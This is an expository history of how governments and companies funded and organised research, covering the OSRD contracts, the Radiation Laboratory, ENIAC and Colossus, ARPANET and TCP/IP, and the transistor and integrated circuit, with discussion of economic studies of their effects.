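At its first meeting, in July 1940, the NDRC decided to pay other organisations for research instead of doing its own. A year later Roosevelt placed it inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also ran. The OSRD could pay for medical research and for turning research into equipment as well, and it spent $536 million in all. Gross and Sampat describe how its contracts worked.

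A project could start with an idea from a military officer, an Allied government or one of the NDRC's own sections, which were small groups of civilian specialists. A section then wrote a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. To find contractors, the sections used a survey of the country's university laboratories that the NDRC had made in the summer of 1940. They favoured whoever could do good work soonest, with the fewest new staff and buildings, and paid little attention to cost or to spreading the money around. Researchers usually began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before they had a contract.

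The contract committed a laboratory to study a stated problem and report by a certain date, but left the method to the researchers. It usually ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Bush could therefore stop a project easily without managing it day to day. OSRD also paid overheads (a share of general costs such as buildings and administration), which was new and made war work easier for universities and firms to accept.

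Patents were harder to settle. The first NDRC contracts let the government decide who would own any invention. Several companies refused to sign because they would be lending their best staff, at cost, for research close to their own business, and the government might then license the results to their competitors. After long negotiations, the NDRC offered a different clause that gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and the government a permanent free licence to use it for national defence. OSRD kept the original clause for projects in which the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. These included the Radiation Laboratory, so the government had the first claim on what MIT's researchers invented there.

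The Radiation Laboratory was therefore a contract laboratory, in which a university did the work and the state funded and controlled it. It probably also meets the strict 2025 definition of a government-led project, since OSRD decided whether the work continued and the armed forces acquired the results. The professors still had considerable freedom, because OSRD told them which problem to solve but rarely how to solve it.

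MIT's researchers at first expected to hand a working model to a manufacturer and move on. But few companies had experience with microwaves, and hundreds of subcontractors had to learn to make the parts. Manufacturers therefore began sending engineers to the laboratory to study a radar set and prepare drawings. They then built and tested prototypes before starting production. Research Corporation's *Research Corp, MIT Aided WWII Microwave Projects* (2012) describes a model shop that made early versions, some for the armed forces to test and some for the laboratory to improve.

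Bell Laboratories had worked with MIT from the start and engineered radar sets that its sister company Western Electric produced in large numbers. Bush had helped to found Raytheon, a much smaller firm near Boston, in 1922. Its engineers found a way to build magnetrons from stacks of thin copper plates, which was much faster than machining each block. Raytheon became one of the main suppliers and, after the war, a large defence contractor.

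Because OSRD favored speed, about 90 percent of its money went to just ten states. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia complained that big companies and a few universities were getting most of the contracts and often keeping the patents.

### What the contracts did for local industry

The Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of 1945, and OSRD wound up soon afterwards. Because both were short-lived, researchers can study how a burst of public research money affects a place after it stops. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Gross and Sampat collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and identified 3,137 patented inventions that the agency had paid for. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that had OSRD funding and tracked patenting from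 1930 to 1970.

Before 1940, patenting grew at the same rate in clusters that would later get a large share of the patents funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) as in those that would get a small share. After the war, a cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had about 20 percent more patents by 1960, relative to pre-war levels, and 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is, patents in computing and communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back to about their old level when it ended. By 1965 they were more than ten times the pre-war figure.

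Most of the later growth came from firms that had not produced OSRD patents, and from patents that did not cite OSRD inventions. Gross and Sampat found similar effects in clusters with high and low levels of government-funded patenting after the war. They conclude that the wartime work left behind a pool of skilled people and firms, which attracted others. This is plausible, but their test measures government funding for research and would miss many government orders for equipment, so military customers may have done more to keep these places growing than the test can show.

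It is also hard to rule out that OSRD chose places that were about to flourish anyway. Gross and Sampat argue that the agency picked projects to win the war, with little thought for their commercial future, and the matching pre-war trends support them. But the gains came entirely from counties already in the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s, and were about twice as large where there was a leading university. The study therefore gives little reason to expect the same result from a new laboratory in a region without much research. Some of the growth may have come at the expense of other places, because patenting fell in the clusters with the least OSRD funding.

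A comparison with other countries suggests that the United States as a whole gained. In the fields OSRD had funded most heavily, patenting rose over 50 percent more after the war in the United States than in Britain and France. The calculation adjusts for each country's patenting in other fields, so general war damage in Europe should not explain the difference. Heavy American military spending on electronics during the Cold War might explain some of it.

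*Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries* (Gross and Roche, 2026) focuses on radar alone. According to an earlier summary of that research in *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), the Radiation Laboratory left the new electronics industry technical knowledge, trained people, factories that could make the parts, and the armed forces as a major customer. The laboratory's staff also spent their last months there writing up what they had learned, which a commercial publisher issued in 28 volumes.

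Other wartime research stayed secret for longer. In fields such as radar, atomic energy and cryptography, the US Patent Office at times put secrecy orders on more than half of new applications. According to Gross and Sampat, Gross found that these orders drove firms that did not supply the government away from the affected fields and held back inventions that would have built on the secret ones. The orders also kept sensitive technology out of public view.

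### ENIAC and Colossus

Two wartime computers show the effect of secrecy more clearly. The American one became famous within months of its completion, while the British one stayed secret for about thirty years.

The US Army needed firing tables, which gunners used to aim at different ranges and in different weather. A person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out the path of one shell, and each table needed thousands of paths. John Mauchly and Presper Eckert, of the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school, proposed an electronic machine with thousands of valves. Some of the NDRC's computing advisers were sceptical, since valves often failed and a machine with so many might never run for long. But the Army's ballistics laboratory had its own money, and in June 1943 it signed a contract with the university for the machine, which was named ENIAC. If OSRD had been the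 only source of research money, ENIAC might not have been built.

ENIAC was not ready until late 1945, after the war ended. It had about 18,000 valves, cost nearly $500,000 and could do 5,000 additions a second, fast enough to calculate a shell's path in about half a minute. Its first large job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. It could work on many kinds of problem, but its operators had to reset switches and move cables for each new one, which could take days.

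The team had begun planning a better machine before ENIAC was finished. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had joined as an adviser, described its design in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. The new computer would hold its instructions in the same electronic memory as its data, so changing the program would no longer require rewiring the machine. Herman Goldstine, an Army officer on the project, sent copies to other researchers. The Army and the university showed ENIAC to the press in February 1946, and that summer the university ran a course on computer design. Maurice Wilkes attended the course, went home to Cambridge and had a computer of the new type running in 1949. Eckert and Mauchly left the university in a dispute over patent rights and started a company. Their UNIVAC, which the Census Bureau received in 1951, was among the first computers on the market.

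Radar research supplied some of the parts for the first computers. Eckert had worked on a radar device that delayed a signal by sending it as sound through a tube of mercury. He realised that pulses circulating through such a tube could serve as a computer's memory, and both Wilkes's machine and UNIVAC used the idea.

The British Post Office, a government department that also ran the telephone system, built Colossus. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park were trying to read messages that the German high command encrypted with the Lorenz cipher machine. They had to find the starting positions of the machine's wheels, which meant repeatedly comparing long strings of characters. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station in London, suggested doing this electronically. Officials at Bletchley doubted that a machine with so many valves would be reliable, but Flowers knew from using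 them in telephone equipment that they rarely failed if left on, and his managers backed him.

The first Colossus was working at Bletchley by February 1944, almost two years before ENIAC. It had about 1,600 valves and read 5,000 characters a second from a loop of paper tape. Ten Colossi were in use by the end of the war. Operators could change the tests it ran by setting switches and plugs, but it was designed for codebreaking and was not a general calculator.

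After the war the government broke up eight of the machines and kept two for intelligence work. Flowers burned his plans on official orders, and he and his colleagues could not tell anyone about their work until the 1970s. He reportedly asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine, and the bank refused because it did not believe one would work.

Colossus influenced later computers only through the few people who knew about it. Max Newman, who had led the codebreaking section that used the machines, founded a computing laboratory at the University of Manchester. He knew that large electronic machines could be reliable, but he could not publish the evidence. In June 1948 two former radar engineers at Manchester, Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn, ran the first program held in a computer's electronic memory. Their machine was based on the idea published in von Neumann's report.

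Despite the secrecy around Colossus, the British universities of Manchester and Cambridge both had new stored-program machines running before any American group finished one. American companies later took the lead for several reasons other than secrecy, including a larger home market and many more military orders. But within about a year of its completion, ENIAC had a published successor design, a course for outsiders and a company founded by its inventors. Colossus had none of these, although it was built earlier and had proved itself in daily use.

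## A government agency funding outside researchers: the internet

OSRD closed after the war, but a smaller agency later adopted its way of working. In 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the US Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972). ARPA had no laboratory of its own and, like OSRD, hired universities and companies to do its research. Bonvillian calls it the main heir of the wartime laboratories. Most other post-war science agencies paid only for basic research and left others to develop the results, while ARPA would also pay to build a working system. Its best-known product is ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet.

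### Two inventions of packet switching

A telephone call in the 1960s kept a line open until one person hung up. Someone typing to a distant computer over such a line used at most a few percent of its capacity. Packet switching cuts each message into short blocks, labels each block with its destination and sends them separately through a chain of small computers. Each computer stores a block briefly, checks it for errors and passes it on along whichever line looks fastest. The computer at the far end puts the message back together. Many users can therefore share one line, and traffic can go around a line that has failed.

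Paul Baran worked out the idea at RAND, a Californian research organisation funded mainly by the Air Force. He wanted a network that could still carry orders after a nuclear attack, so that neither superpower would feel it had to fire first. He found that a network with three or four times the minimum number of links would be almost as robust as theory allowed. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) proposed a single network for all kinds of digital traffic. RAND chose not to patent or classify the main reports, partly because Baran thought Americans would be safer if the Soviet Union had such a network too.

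The Air Force would have needed AT&T to build the network, because the company had a monopoly on long-distance lines. In *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990), Baran said that AT&T's senior engineers insisted the plan could not work. One of them added that even if it could, AT&T was not going to help create "a competitor to ourselves". Despite this opposition, RAND's *Recommendation to the Air Staff* (1965) urged the Air Force to go ahead, and an outside review agreed. Then the Defense Department's lawyers ruled that the job belonged to the new Defense Communications Agency, whose staff, in Baran's view, knew nothing about digital technology. Baran and an ally in the Pentagon agreed in 1966 that the agency should not get the money, because a botched attempt would discredit the idea for years.

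Donald Davies independently invented packet switching in 1965 at the National Physical Laboratory, a British government laboratory, and gave it its name. He was thinking about commercial computing, not war. In *Interview of Donald Davies* (Pelkey, 2010), he recalled realising at once that he would have to convince the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones. That December, he circulated a proposal for a national network. He remembered the replies as "none destructive, but none very enthusiastic", according to the website History of Computer Communications.

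Davies had only enough money for a network on the laboratory's own site. He asked for £200,000 in 1967, more than half of it for a shared file store (Campbell-Kelly, 1988, *Data Communications at the National Physical Laboratory (1965-1975)*). The network began work in 1970 and served about 200 terminals by 1975. The Post Office did not open a full commercial packet service until 1981, and that service used technology from Telenet, an American company that had grown out of ARPANET. In 1968, Stanley Gill, a London professor who campaigned for a national network, had written an optimistic private forecast and another, "along familiar lines", in which the Post Office ended up choosing American equipment.

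### How ARPA built its network

ARPA's computing office, which also paid for much of the early research on AI, was supporting expensive computers at universities across the country, and it wanted researchers at one site to be able to use the machines and programs at another. Popular histories often say that the Defense Department created the internet to survive a nuclear war. *Where Good Technologies Come From* (Aki, Arnold and colleagues, 2010) repeats this story, which confuses ARPA's plan with Baran's plan for a network that could survive an attack. Vint Cerf, who later helped to design the internet, told the Internet Hall of Fame that Baran himself was careful to say his work had not led to ARPANET. Baran's work did influence the design, however. His calendar shows several meetings about the network in 1967, some with Lawrence Roberts, who managed the project for ARPA.

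By his own account, Robert Taylor, the head of the computing office, got approval and a million dollars from ARPA's director in a twenty-minute meeting in 1966. Roberts then had to win over the researchers, many of whom did not want strangers using their computers. ARPA was paying for those computers, so it could make cooperation a condition of further support. At a conference in Tennessee in October 1967, Roberts heard a member of Davies's group describe packet switching, which *ARPANET, Part 3* (2019) counts as the last major technical piece of the plan.

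In July 1968 ARPA invited companies to bid to build Interface Message Processors, the small computers that would do the switching. IBM and Control Data, two of the largest computer makers, declined because they had no suitable low-cost machine. ARPA received twelve bids. Roberts thought the final two, from Raytheon and from Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), were equally good. *History of Computer Communications* quotes him as saying that he chose BBN because it had a small, tight team, while Raytheon had many layers of managers and might miss its deadlines. BBN had begun as an acoustics consultancy, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* calls its victory something of a surprise. The Good Science Project points out that BBN, as a research firm, could also take on a long engineering job that would have suited an academic laboratory badly.

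The contract with Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) took effect on 2 January 1969 and was worth $1,077,727, according to the firm's first quarterly report, *Interface Message Processors for the ARPA Computer Network* (1969). BBN delivered the first switch to the University of California, Los Angeles, on 30 August. The first link, to the Stanford Research Institute, began working on 29 October over a line leased from AT&T, and crashed after the first two letters of the word "login". By the end of the year, switches at Santa Barbara and the University of Utah had brought the total to four. ARPA kept adding sites, and by January 1972 the contract had grown to $5,454,787, according to BBN's report for that quarter.

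BBN supplied the switches, but the network also needed protocols, the rules that let different makes of computer exchange data. ARPA left the writing of these to an informal group of people from the sites, many of them graduate students. The group was slow to agree, but its protocols worked.

Bolt Beranek and Newman's *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), written for the agency, suggests several reasons for the network's success. The work was unclassified. Sites did not pay for the service in the early years, so people could experiment without justifying the cost. The network did not have to connect to any older system, and its builders could largely ignore who was allowed to use it. ARPA also funded both the network and its first users, and could press them to cooperate. Some of these freedoms caused problems later, since the internet's designers also gave security a low priority.

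People used the network somewhat differently from how ARPA had planned. Running programs on distant machines, one of the original aims, caught on slowly, and an attempt to keep an online catalogue of what each site offered largely failed. Electronic mail was the success, and BBN's history calls it the largest surprise of the programme.

ARPA did not want to run a communications service indefinitely. According to Vice's *Remember That Time AT&T Almost Bought the Internet*, Roberts recalled offering AT&T the whole network for almost nothing in the early 1970s, and AT&T replying that it was incompatible with the telephone system. Cerf (2019), in *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways*, doubts this and believes that ARPA only invited AT&T to take part. Roberts's own 1978 paper, written much closer to the events, mentions an offer of "part of the ARPANET", so the later account is probably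 exaggerated. In 1975 ARPA handed the network, by then a working system with an experienced contractor, to the Defense Communications Agency, which Baran had refused to trust with his own network.

ARPANET was a government-led project even under the strict 2025 definition. ARPA decided whether the work went on, and the government owned the equipment.

### From ARPANET to the internet

By 1973 ARPA was also paying for radio and satellite packet networks, which differed from ARPANET in packet size and speed. Robert Kahn, who had moved from BBN to ARPA, and Vint Cerf, then at Stanford, designed a way to join the networks and published it in 1974. Each network would keep its own internal workings. Computers called gateways would pass packets from one network to the next, using a common system of addresses. The networks would not have to guarantee delivery, because the computers at each end would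 detect missing packets and resend them. The design, which borrowed from the French government research network CYCLADES, became two protocols, TCP and IP. Any network that could carry their packets could join.

ARPA then used its power as funder to get the protocols adopted. It paid for versions that ran on common computers, including one that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed with its Unix operating system. ARPANET's managers set 1 January 1983 as the date for every site to change over, and during 1982 they briefly switched off the old protocol to hurry the slower sites. Later in 1983 the Defense Department moved its military sites to a separate network and left ARPANET to researchers.

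A civilian agency soon ran the main research network. The National Science Foundation, which funds American university science, opened a network in 1986 to connect its supercomputer centres, and required it to use TCP/IP. In 1987 the foundation hired Merit, an organisation run by Michigan's universities, to rebuild the central part, or backbone, with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Both companies contributed equipment and services, and the state of Michigan added money. Universities joined through regional networks. The Defense Department shut ARPANET down in 1990 because the newer network had made it redundant.

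The foundation allowed only research and education traffic on its backbone, so new firms such as PSINet and UUNET built networks for companies that wanted to use the internet for business. The foundation also encouraged the regional networks to find commercial customers. In 1992 Congress relaxed the rules, and on 30 April 1995 the foundation shut its backbone down and left the traffic to commercial carriers. It had spent about $200 million on the programme. No single body has run the internet since, although the US government kept a supervisory role over its system of names and addresses until 2016.

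Most of the public came to the internet through the World Wide Web, which had a different origin. Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva funded by European governments, proposed it in 1989 as a way for physicists to keep track of documents. CERN never made it a formal project, but his manager let him work on it. In April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software, so anyone could use it for free. That year students and staff at a University of Illinois centre funded by the National Science Foundation released Mosaic, the first widely popular browser. Several of them left to join Netscape, an investor-funded company that went public in August 1995.

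### The dispute over credit

Nelson and Arrow had given reasons for the state to pay for research that firms neglect. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that the American state did much more than this, taking risks that private investors would not and creating new markets, while companies such as Apple kept most of the profits. The internet is one of her main examples. Aki and colleagues had already made a similar case by tracing the main parts of the iPhone to public programmes.

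Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi replied in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that paying for an early part of something is not the same as creating it. Governments fund so many things that some are bound to appear in the history of any successful product. McCloskey and Mingardi argue that the value comes from entrepreneurs who test ideas on paying customers, and that the officials who funded ARPANET had no such result in mind.

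| Step | Funder | Performer | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of packet switching, 1960–66 | US Air Force, British government | RAND, National Physical Laboratory | Mostly the researchers |
| First large network, 1969–75 | ARPA | BBN and universities, on leased telephone lines | ARPA |
| Joining networks with TCP/IP, 1973–83 | ARPA | Stanford, BBN, University College London and others | ARPA and the Defense Department |
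| National backbone, 1986–95 | National Science Foundation, with help from IBM, MCI and Michigan | Merit, IBM, MCI | National Science Foundation |
| The web and wide use, from 1991 | CERN and the National Science Foundation, then investors and customers | CERN, University of Illinois, Netscape, internet providers | No single body |

Governments paid for both inventions of packet switching, as Mazzucato would expect. But the history is weaker evidence that private firms avoid risk. AT&T, which resisted Baran, was a monopoly that the American government regulated and protected, and the Post Office, which was slow to act on Davies's idea, belonged to the British state. Both already had a telephone network and no competitor. In 1968 the American government helped open its market by ruling that customers could attach other companies' equipment to AT&T's lines, which made modems much easier to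 sell.

Mazzucato's case is strongest for the first network and for TCP/IP, and McCloskey and Mingardi's phrase about early parts describes neither well. ARPA ordered a complete national network, paid for it, recruited its users and made them adopt the protocols that the internet still runs on. Companies would have built computer networks without ARPA. IBM and American Airlines had a reservation system spanning the continent by 1964, and Tymnet, a private network, developed in parallel with ARPANET. But these networks served one company's customers or used one company's methods. IBM wanted its customers to use its own system, and Cerf (2026), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 77, Issue 55*, remembers making little progress with IBM or Bell Laboratories on TCP/IP. A computer maker had little reason to pay for a standard that would help its customers buy from rivals. Without public money, companies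 would probably have built several large networks that connected poorly with each other, at least for some years.

The evidence on whether the state created the market is mixed. The National Science Foundation's backbone gave private providers a large body of trained users, and its ban on commercial traffic left commercial customers to them. But the government was not following a single far-sighted plan, because other parts of it were backing a different technology. From 1990 federal agencies were supposed to buy computers that supported OSI, a set of protocols that rivalled the internet's TCP/IP. International committees had designed OSI, and European governments also favoured it. Most users kept TCP/IP because it already worked and was easy to obtain, and the government dropped the OSI requirement in 1995.

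McCloskey and Mingardi have a stronger case about how the internet came into wide use. No official planned search engines or online shops, and private money paid for most of the cables and services that reached homes. But the web and the first popular browser came from publicly funded laboratories. The people who made them had a great deal of freedom, and their funders had not asked for either.

### Attempts to copy ARPA

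ARPANET is one success from an agency that expects many of its projects to fail, so it cannot show how well this way of funding research works in general. Several governments have tried to copy ARPA, with mixed results.

In 2002 the US Congress created a version of ARPA for homeland security. It had a similar name and hired some people from the original, but other managers in its department kept control of much of the research money, and the new agency never had ARPA's independence. A programme manager like Roberts is useful only if he can choose a contractor and spend the money without needing approval from a long chain of officials.

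ARPA-E, which funds energy technology, received its first money in 2009 and has followed the original more closely. In *Nature Energy*, Anna Goldstein and colleagues (2020) compared the first start-ups it supported with similar clean-energy companies. The supported companies filed patents at about twice the rate but had no clear advantage in raising private investment, surviving or finding a buyer. ARPA-E seems to help companies invent things, but it cannot supply the customers and factories that a new energy technology needs. Britain's version, ARIA, began work in 2023, and the American one for health research dates from 2022, so it is too early to judge either by its products.

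ARPANET avoided ARPA-E's problem with customers because ARPA was already paying the researchers who became the network's first users, and other government agencies joined quickly. History of Computer Communications reports that by June 1974 those agencies had 20 of the network's 46 switches, while private companies other than government contractors had five.

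## Company laboratories and military buyers: the transistor and the integrated circuit

AT&T, whose engineers told Baran that his network could not work, also owned Bell Laboratories, the most productive industrial laboratory of its time. In 1947 Bell Laboratories used AT&T's own money to invent the transistor, a small solid device that amplifies an electric current or switches it on and off. A modern chip contains billions of transistors. About ten years after the transistor was invented, two smaller companies found ways to make a whole circuit in one piece of material, called an integrated circuit. The American armed forces and space agency bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits.

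### Why a telephone monopoly paid for research

In the early 1950s AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its operating companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which worked from Bell Laboratories' designs. Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs, including research, and earn a set return. A long project was therefore much less risky for AT&T than for a firm with competitors. *Edison's Legacy*, an American Affairs essay by Henry Kressel, who used to run electronics research at RCA, credits this monopoly with making long-term research affordable.

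AT&T also had good reasons to want new devices. Long-distance calls faded along the way, and the vacuum tubes that amplified them were bulky, used a lot of power and burned out. Telephone exchanges connected calls with mechanical relays. *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the electronics industry (Slomovic, 1988), reports that by 1938 or 1939 Bell's research director, Mervin Kelly, knew electronic switches would eventually have to replace the relays for the network to handle growing traffic.

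Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research suits firms with many product lines, and in *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962) he used the transistor as a case study. He wrote that Bell Laboratories had about 11,000 employees by then, but only about 500 of its scientists and engineers did research, while the others developed equipment. The company could not predict what a better understanding of solids would lead to, but the telephone network used so many kinds of component that some of the results were almost sure to be useful.

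### From radar crystals to the transistor

Germanium and silicon are semiconductors, which conduct electricity less well than metals. A tiny amount of another element changes how they conduct. Some impurities add spare electrons, which makes the crystal n-type. Others create holes where electrons are missing, which move through the crystal like positive charges and make it p-type. Wartime radar sets used such crystals to detect very short waves, so Bell and Purdue University had learned to purify germanium and silicon and to add impurities in exact amounts. Government radar contracts had paid for much of this work.

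In the summer of 1945 the physicist William Shockley persuaded Kelly to bring Bell's solid-state researchers together in one department. Its budget of about half a million dollars a year was enough for 20 to 30 scientists, probably fewer than half of whom worked on semiconductors. The semiconductor group included Walter Brattain, a skilled experimenter, and John Bardeen, a theorist from outside Bell. A physical chemist and a circuit expert joined later, and Bell's metallurgists supplied the crystals. Shockley hoped to make an amplifier, but in its early reports the group described its purpose as learning about semiconductors and did not mention amplifiers.

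Shockley's first design used an electric field from outside the crystal to change the number of electrons free to carry current. In tests in 1946 and 1947, the effect was sometimes in the wrong direction and otherwise about a thousandth of what he had calculated. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field, and he and Brattain began experiments to test this and find a way around it. In December 1947, during an experiment with another purpose, they placed two metal contacts very close together on a piece of germanium and found that current through one increased the current through the other. Holes were entering the n-type crystal at the first contact and flowing to the second. Researchers had mostly ignored such *minority carriers*, which are holes in n-type material and electrons in p-type.

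This was the point-contact transistor. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) says it had almost no commercial impact in its first ten years. The important version was the junction transistor, which Shockley worked out on paper in January 1948. It has a thin p-type layer between two n-type layers, and a small change in voltage across the first junction produces a larger change in the circuit on the other side. It needed extremely regular crystals, so Gordon Teal and a colleague developed a way to pull single crystals out of molten germanium. Bell had a reliable junction transistor by 1951.

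Nelson argues that no manager could have planned this sequence, because nobody saw the best design until the first one had failed. Bell let its researchers choose their own problems and help each other without asking permission. It kept the work relevant mainly through hiring, employing no geneticists and few organic chemists. Managers sometimes stepped in, as when they asked Karl Jansky, who had discovered radio waves from space, to work on something else.

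According to Slomovic, military demand had little to do with the invention of the transistor, because the telephone system was a large enough customer to justify the research. Military demand mattered more once Bell had to turn the transistor into a product, since that work cost more than the original research. Early transistors were handmade, and a slammed door could change how they performed. The Army shared the cost of improving them.

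### How the transistor left Bell

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment and asked a court to separate Western Electric from the company. AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging a lot for the transistor. Some Bell engineers also wanted other firms to work on the transistor because Bell could use their improvements. The company first explained the technology to military users and their suppliers in September 1951. In April 1952 it held a nine-day course for more than 100 people from nearly 40 companies. Over 30 companies then took licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties.

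Jack Kilby, who later made the first integrated circuit, attended the course while working for a components maker called Centralab. A small Japanese company, later called Sony, took a licence in 1953 and by 1957 had a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. Bell's staff also took their knowledge to other companies. Teal moved to Texas Instruments in 1952, and in 1954 the company became the first to sell silicon transistors, which work over a wider range of temperatures than germanium ones. The armed forces were important customers for silicon transistors. Shockley left Bell to start his own company near Palo Alto, California, with money from Beckman Instruments. In 1957 eight of his employees, unhappy with his management, left to found Fairchild Semiconductor.

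The Defense Department, which depended on Bell's research, lobbied against breaking up AT&T. In the settlement of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of other industries. It also had to license all its existing patents free of charge, except to three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force, and more than half of them were mainly useful outside telecommunications.

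Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on the Bell patents. They counted citations, which give a rough measure of follow-on inventions because a later patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before the lawsuit. Other companies cited the two groups at about the same rate from 1949 to 1954. Citations to the Bell patents then rose, and over five years they were 17 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, older companies.

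There was no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones, so rivals had almost no customers even though they could use the patents for free.

This comparison covers only patents published before 1949, which excludes the two main transistor patents. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) used a similar method to study the 1952 licences and found that citations to patents by Bell's transistor researchers rose by about 135 percent relative to similar patents. This estimate is rough because it rests on 72 patents, many of them older than the transistor, and because it is hard to find a fair comparison for such an unusual invention. Citations did not rise further when royalties ended in 1956, which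 suggests that access and training mattered more than price. The transistor was therefore already spreading before the settlement, although the lawsuit was probably one reason AT&T had licensed it so freely.

### The integrated circuit

By the late 1950s individual transistors were fairly reliable, but a computer needed thousands of components. Workers had to join them by hand, and every joint could fail. Geoffrey Dummer, an engineer at a British government radar laboratory, had suggested in 1952 that a whole circuit could be made as one solid block with no connecting wires. The British armed forces never backed the idea with large orders.

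The American armed forces spent much more on making electronics smaller, but they backed other methods, none of which produced the integrated circuit. The Navy spent about $5 million on automatic assembly of circuits, and the Army spent $26 million, mostly at RCA, on stacks of tiny components. The Air Force wanted materials that would do the job of a circuit without separate parts.

Kilby had moved to Texas Instruments in 1958. He wanted to make every part of a circuit, including the resistors and capacitors, from the same semiconductor as the transistors. He showed a working circuit on a single bar of germanium on 12 September that year. The company paid for this work, although Kilby knew the government was interested. The Air Force then gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop silicon circuits for particular tasks.

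Kilby's circuits still needed fine wires attached by hand. Fairchild solved that problem with the planar process, which Jean Hoerni had developed there to make better transistors. Engineers heat a slice of silicon until a layer of oxide forms on its surface. They then use light and a patterned mask to open small windows in the oxide, and let impurities into the silicon through them. They repeat this for each region of the circuit, and the oxide protects and insulates what is underneath. In 1959 Robert Noyce, one of Fairchild's founders, realised that metal lines printed on top of the oxide could connect the parts. One slice could then hold hundreds of identical circuits, all made at the same time. Noyce eventually won the patent dispute with Texas Instruments.

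### The first customers

Commercial buyers were not enthusiastic about integrated circuits. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, decided not to use them in its new System/360 computers. But missiles and spacecraft had to be light and could not be repaired in flight, so their designers would pay much more for a small, reliable computer. War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes an Air Force demonstration in which Texas Instruments built two equivalent computers, one with 9,000 separate components and the other with 587 integrated circuits.

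In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo moon programme would use integrated circuits. The Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both took a considerable risk on a new technology. The sales figures in the table come from History of Computer Communications, and the average prices come from the economist John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry.

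| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Sales to the US government ($ million) | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

Dividing sales by price suggests that output grew from about 80,000 circuits in 1962 to more than 130 million in 1968. Some of the early figures are uncertain. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the military share for 1964 at only about 65 percent. Prices also varied with the type of circuit and the size of the order. An account posted in the online discussion *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy* says the Apollo designers paid $1,000 per chip in their first order, $15 in 1963 and $1.58 by 1969.

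Government orders gave manufacturers a reason to build production lines, and practice on those lines reduced the number of faulty circuits. By the middle of 1964, the circuits in the Apollo computer had run for 19 million hours with two failures, which was also useful evidence of reliability for commercial buyers. But the companies took risks of their own. In 1964 Fairchild began selling some circuits for less than they cost to make, hoping that larger orders would bring the cost down. The next year, Electronics World reported that some industrial circuits cost a dollar, whereas many components had once cost more than $100.

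The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) credits the Defense Department with a critical role in creating the semiconductor industry. This is fair for large-scale production, since the government was for a time almost the only customer, but less true of the inventions. Companies made those with their own money while the military's miniaturisation programmes pursued other approaches. Without missiles and Apollo, companies would probably still have developed a commercial market, but several years later.

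Procurement also gave the government much less control than it had over the atomic bomb or ARPANET. Texas Instruments and Fairchild owned their designs and could sell to anyone. As the commercial market grew, the government's share of American semiconductor sales fell from 48 percent in 1960 to 6 percent in 1973. By the late 1970s the armed forces had trouble getting advanced chips made to their requirements, and in 1979 the Defense Department started a research programme to develop its own.

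### Xerox PARC

A large company's laboratory can invent things that the company has little use for. Xerox, which made its money from office copiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. PARC hired Robert Taylor, who had started ARPANET, and engineers from a nearby ARPA-supported laboratory that had already developed the mouse and an early form of on-screen windows. During the 1970s PARC's researchers built a personal computer with a graphical display, the laser printer, and Ethernet, which connects computers within a building.

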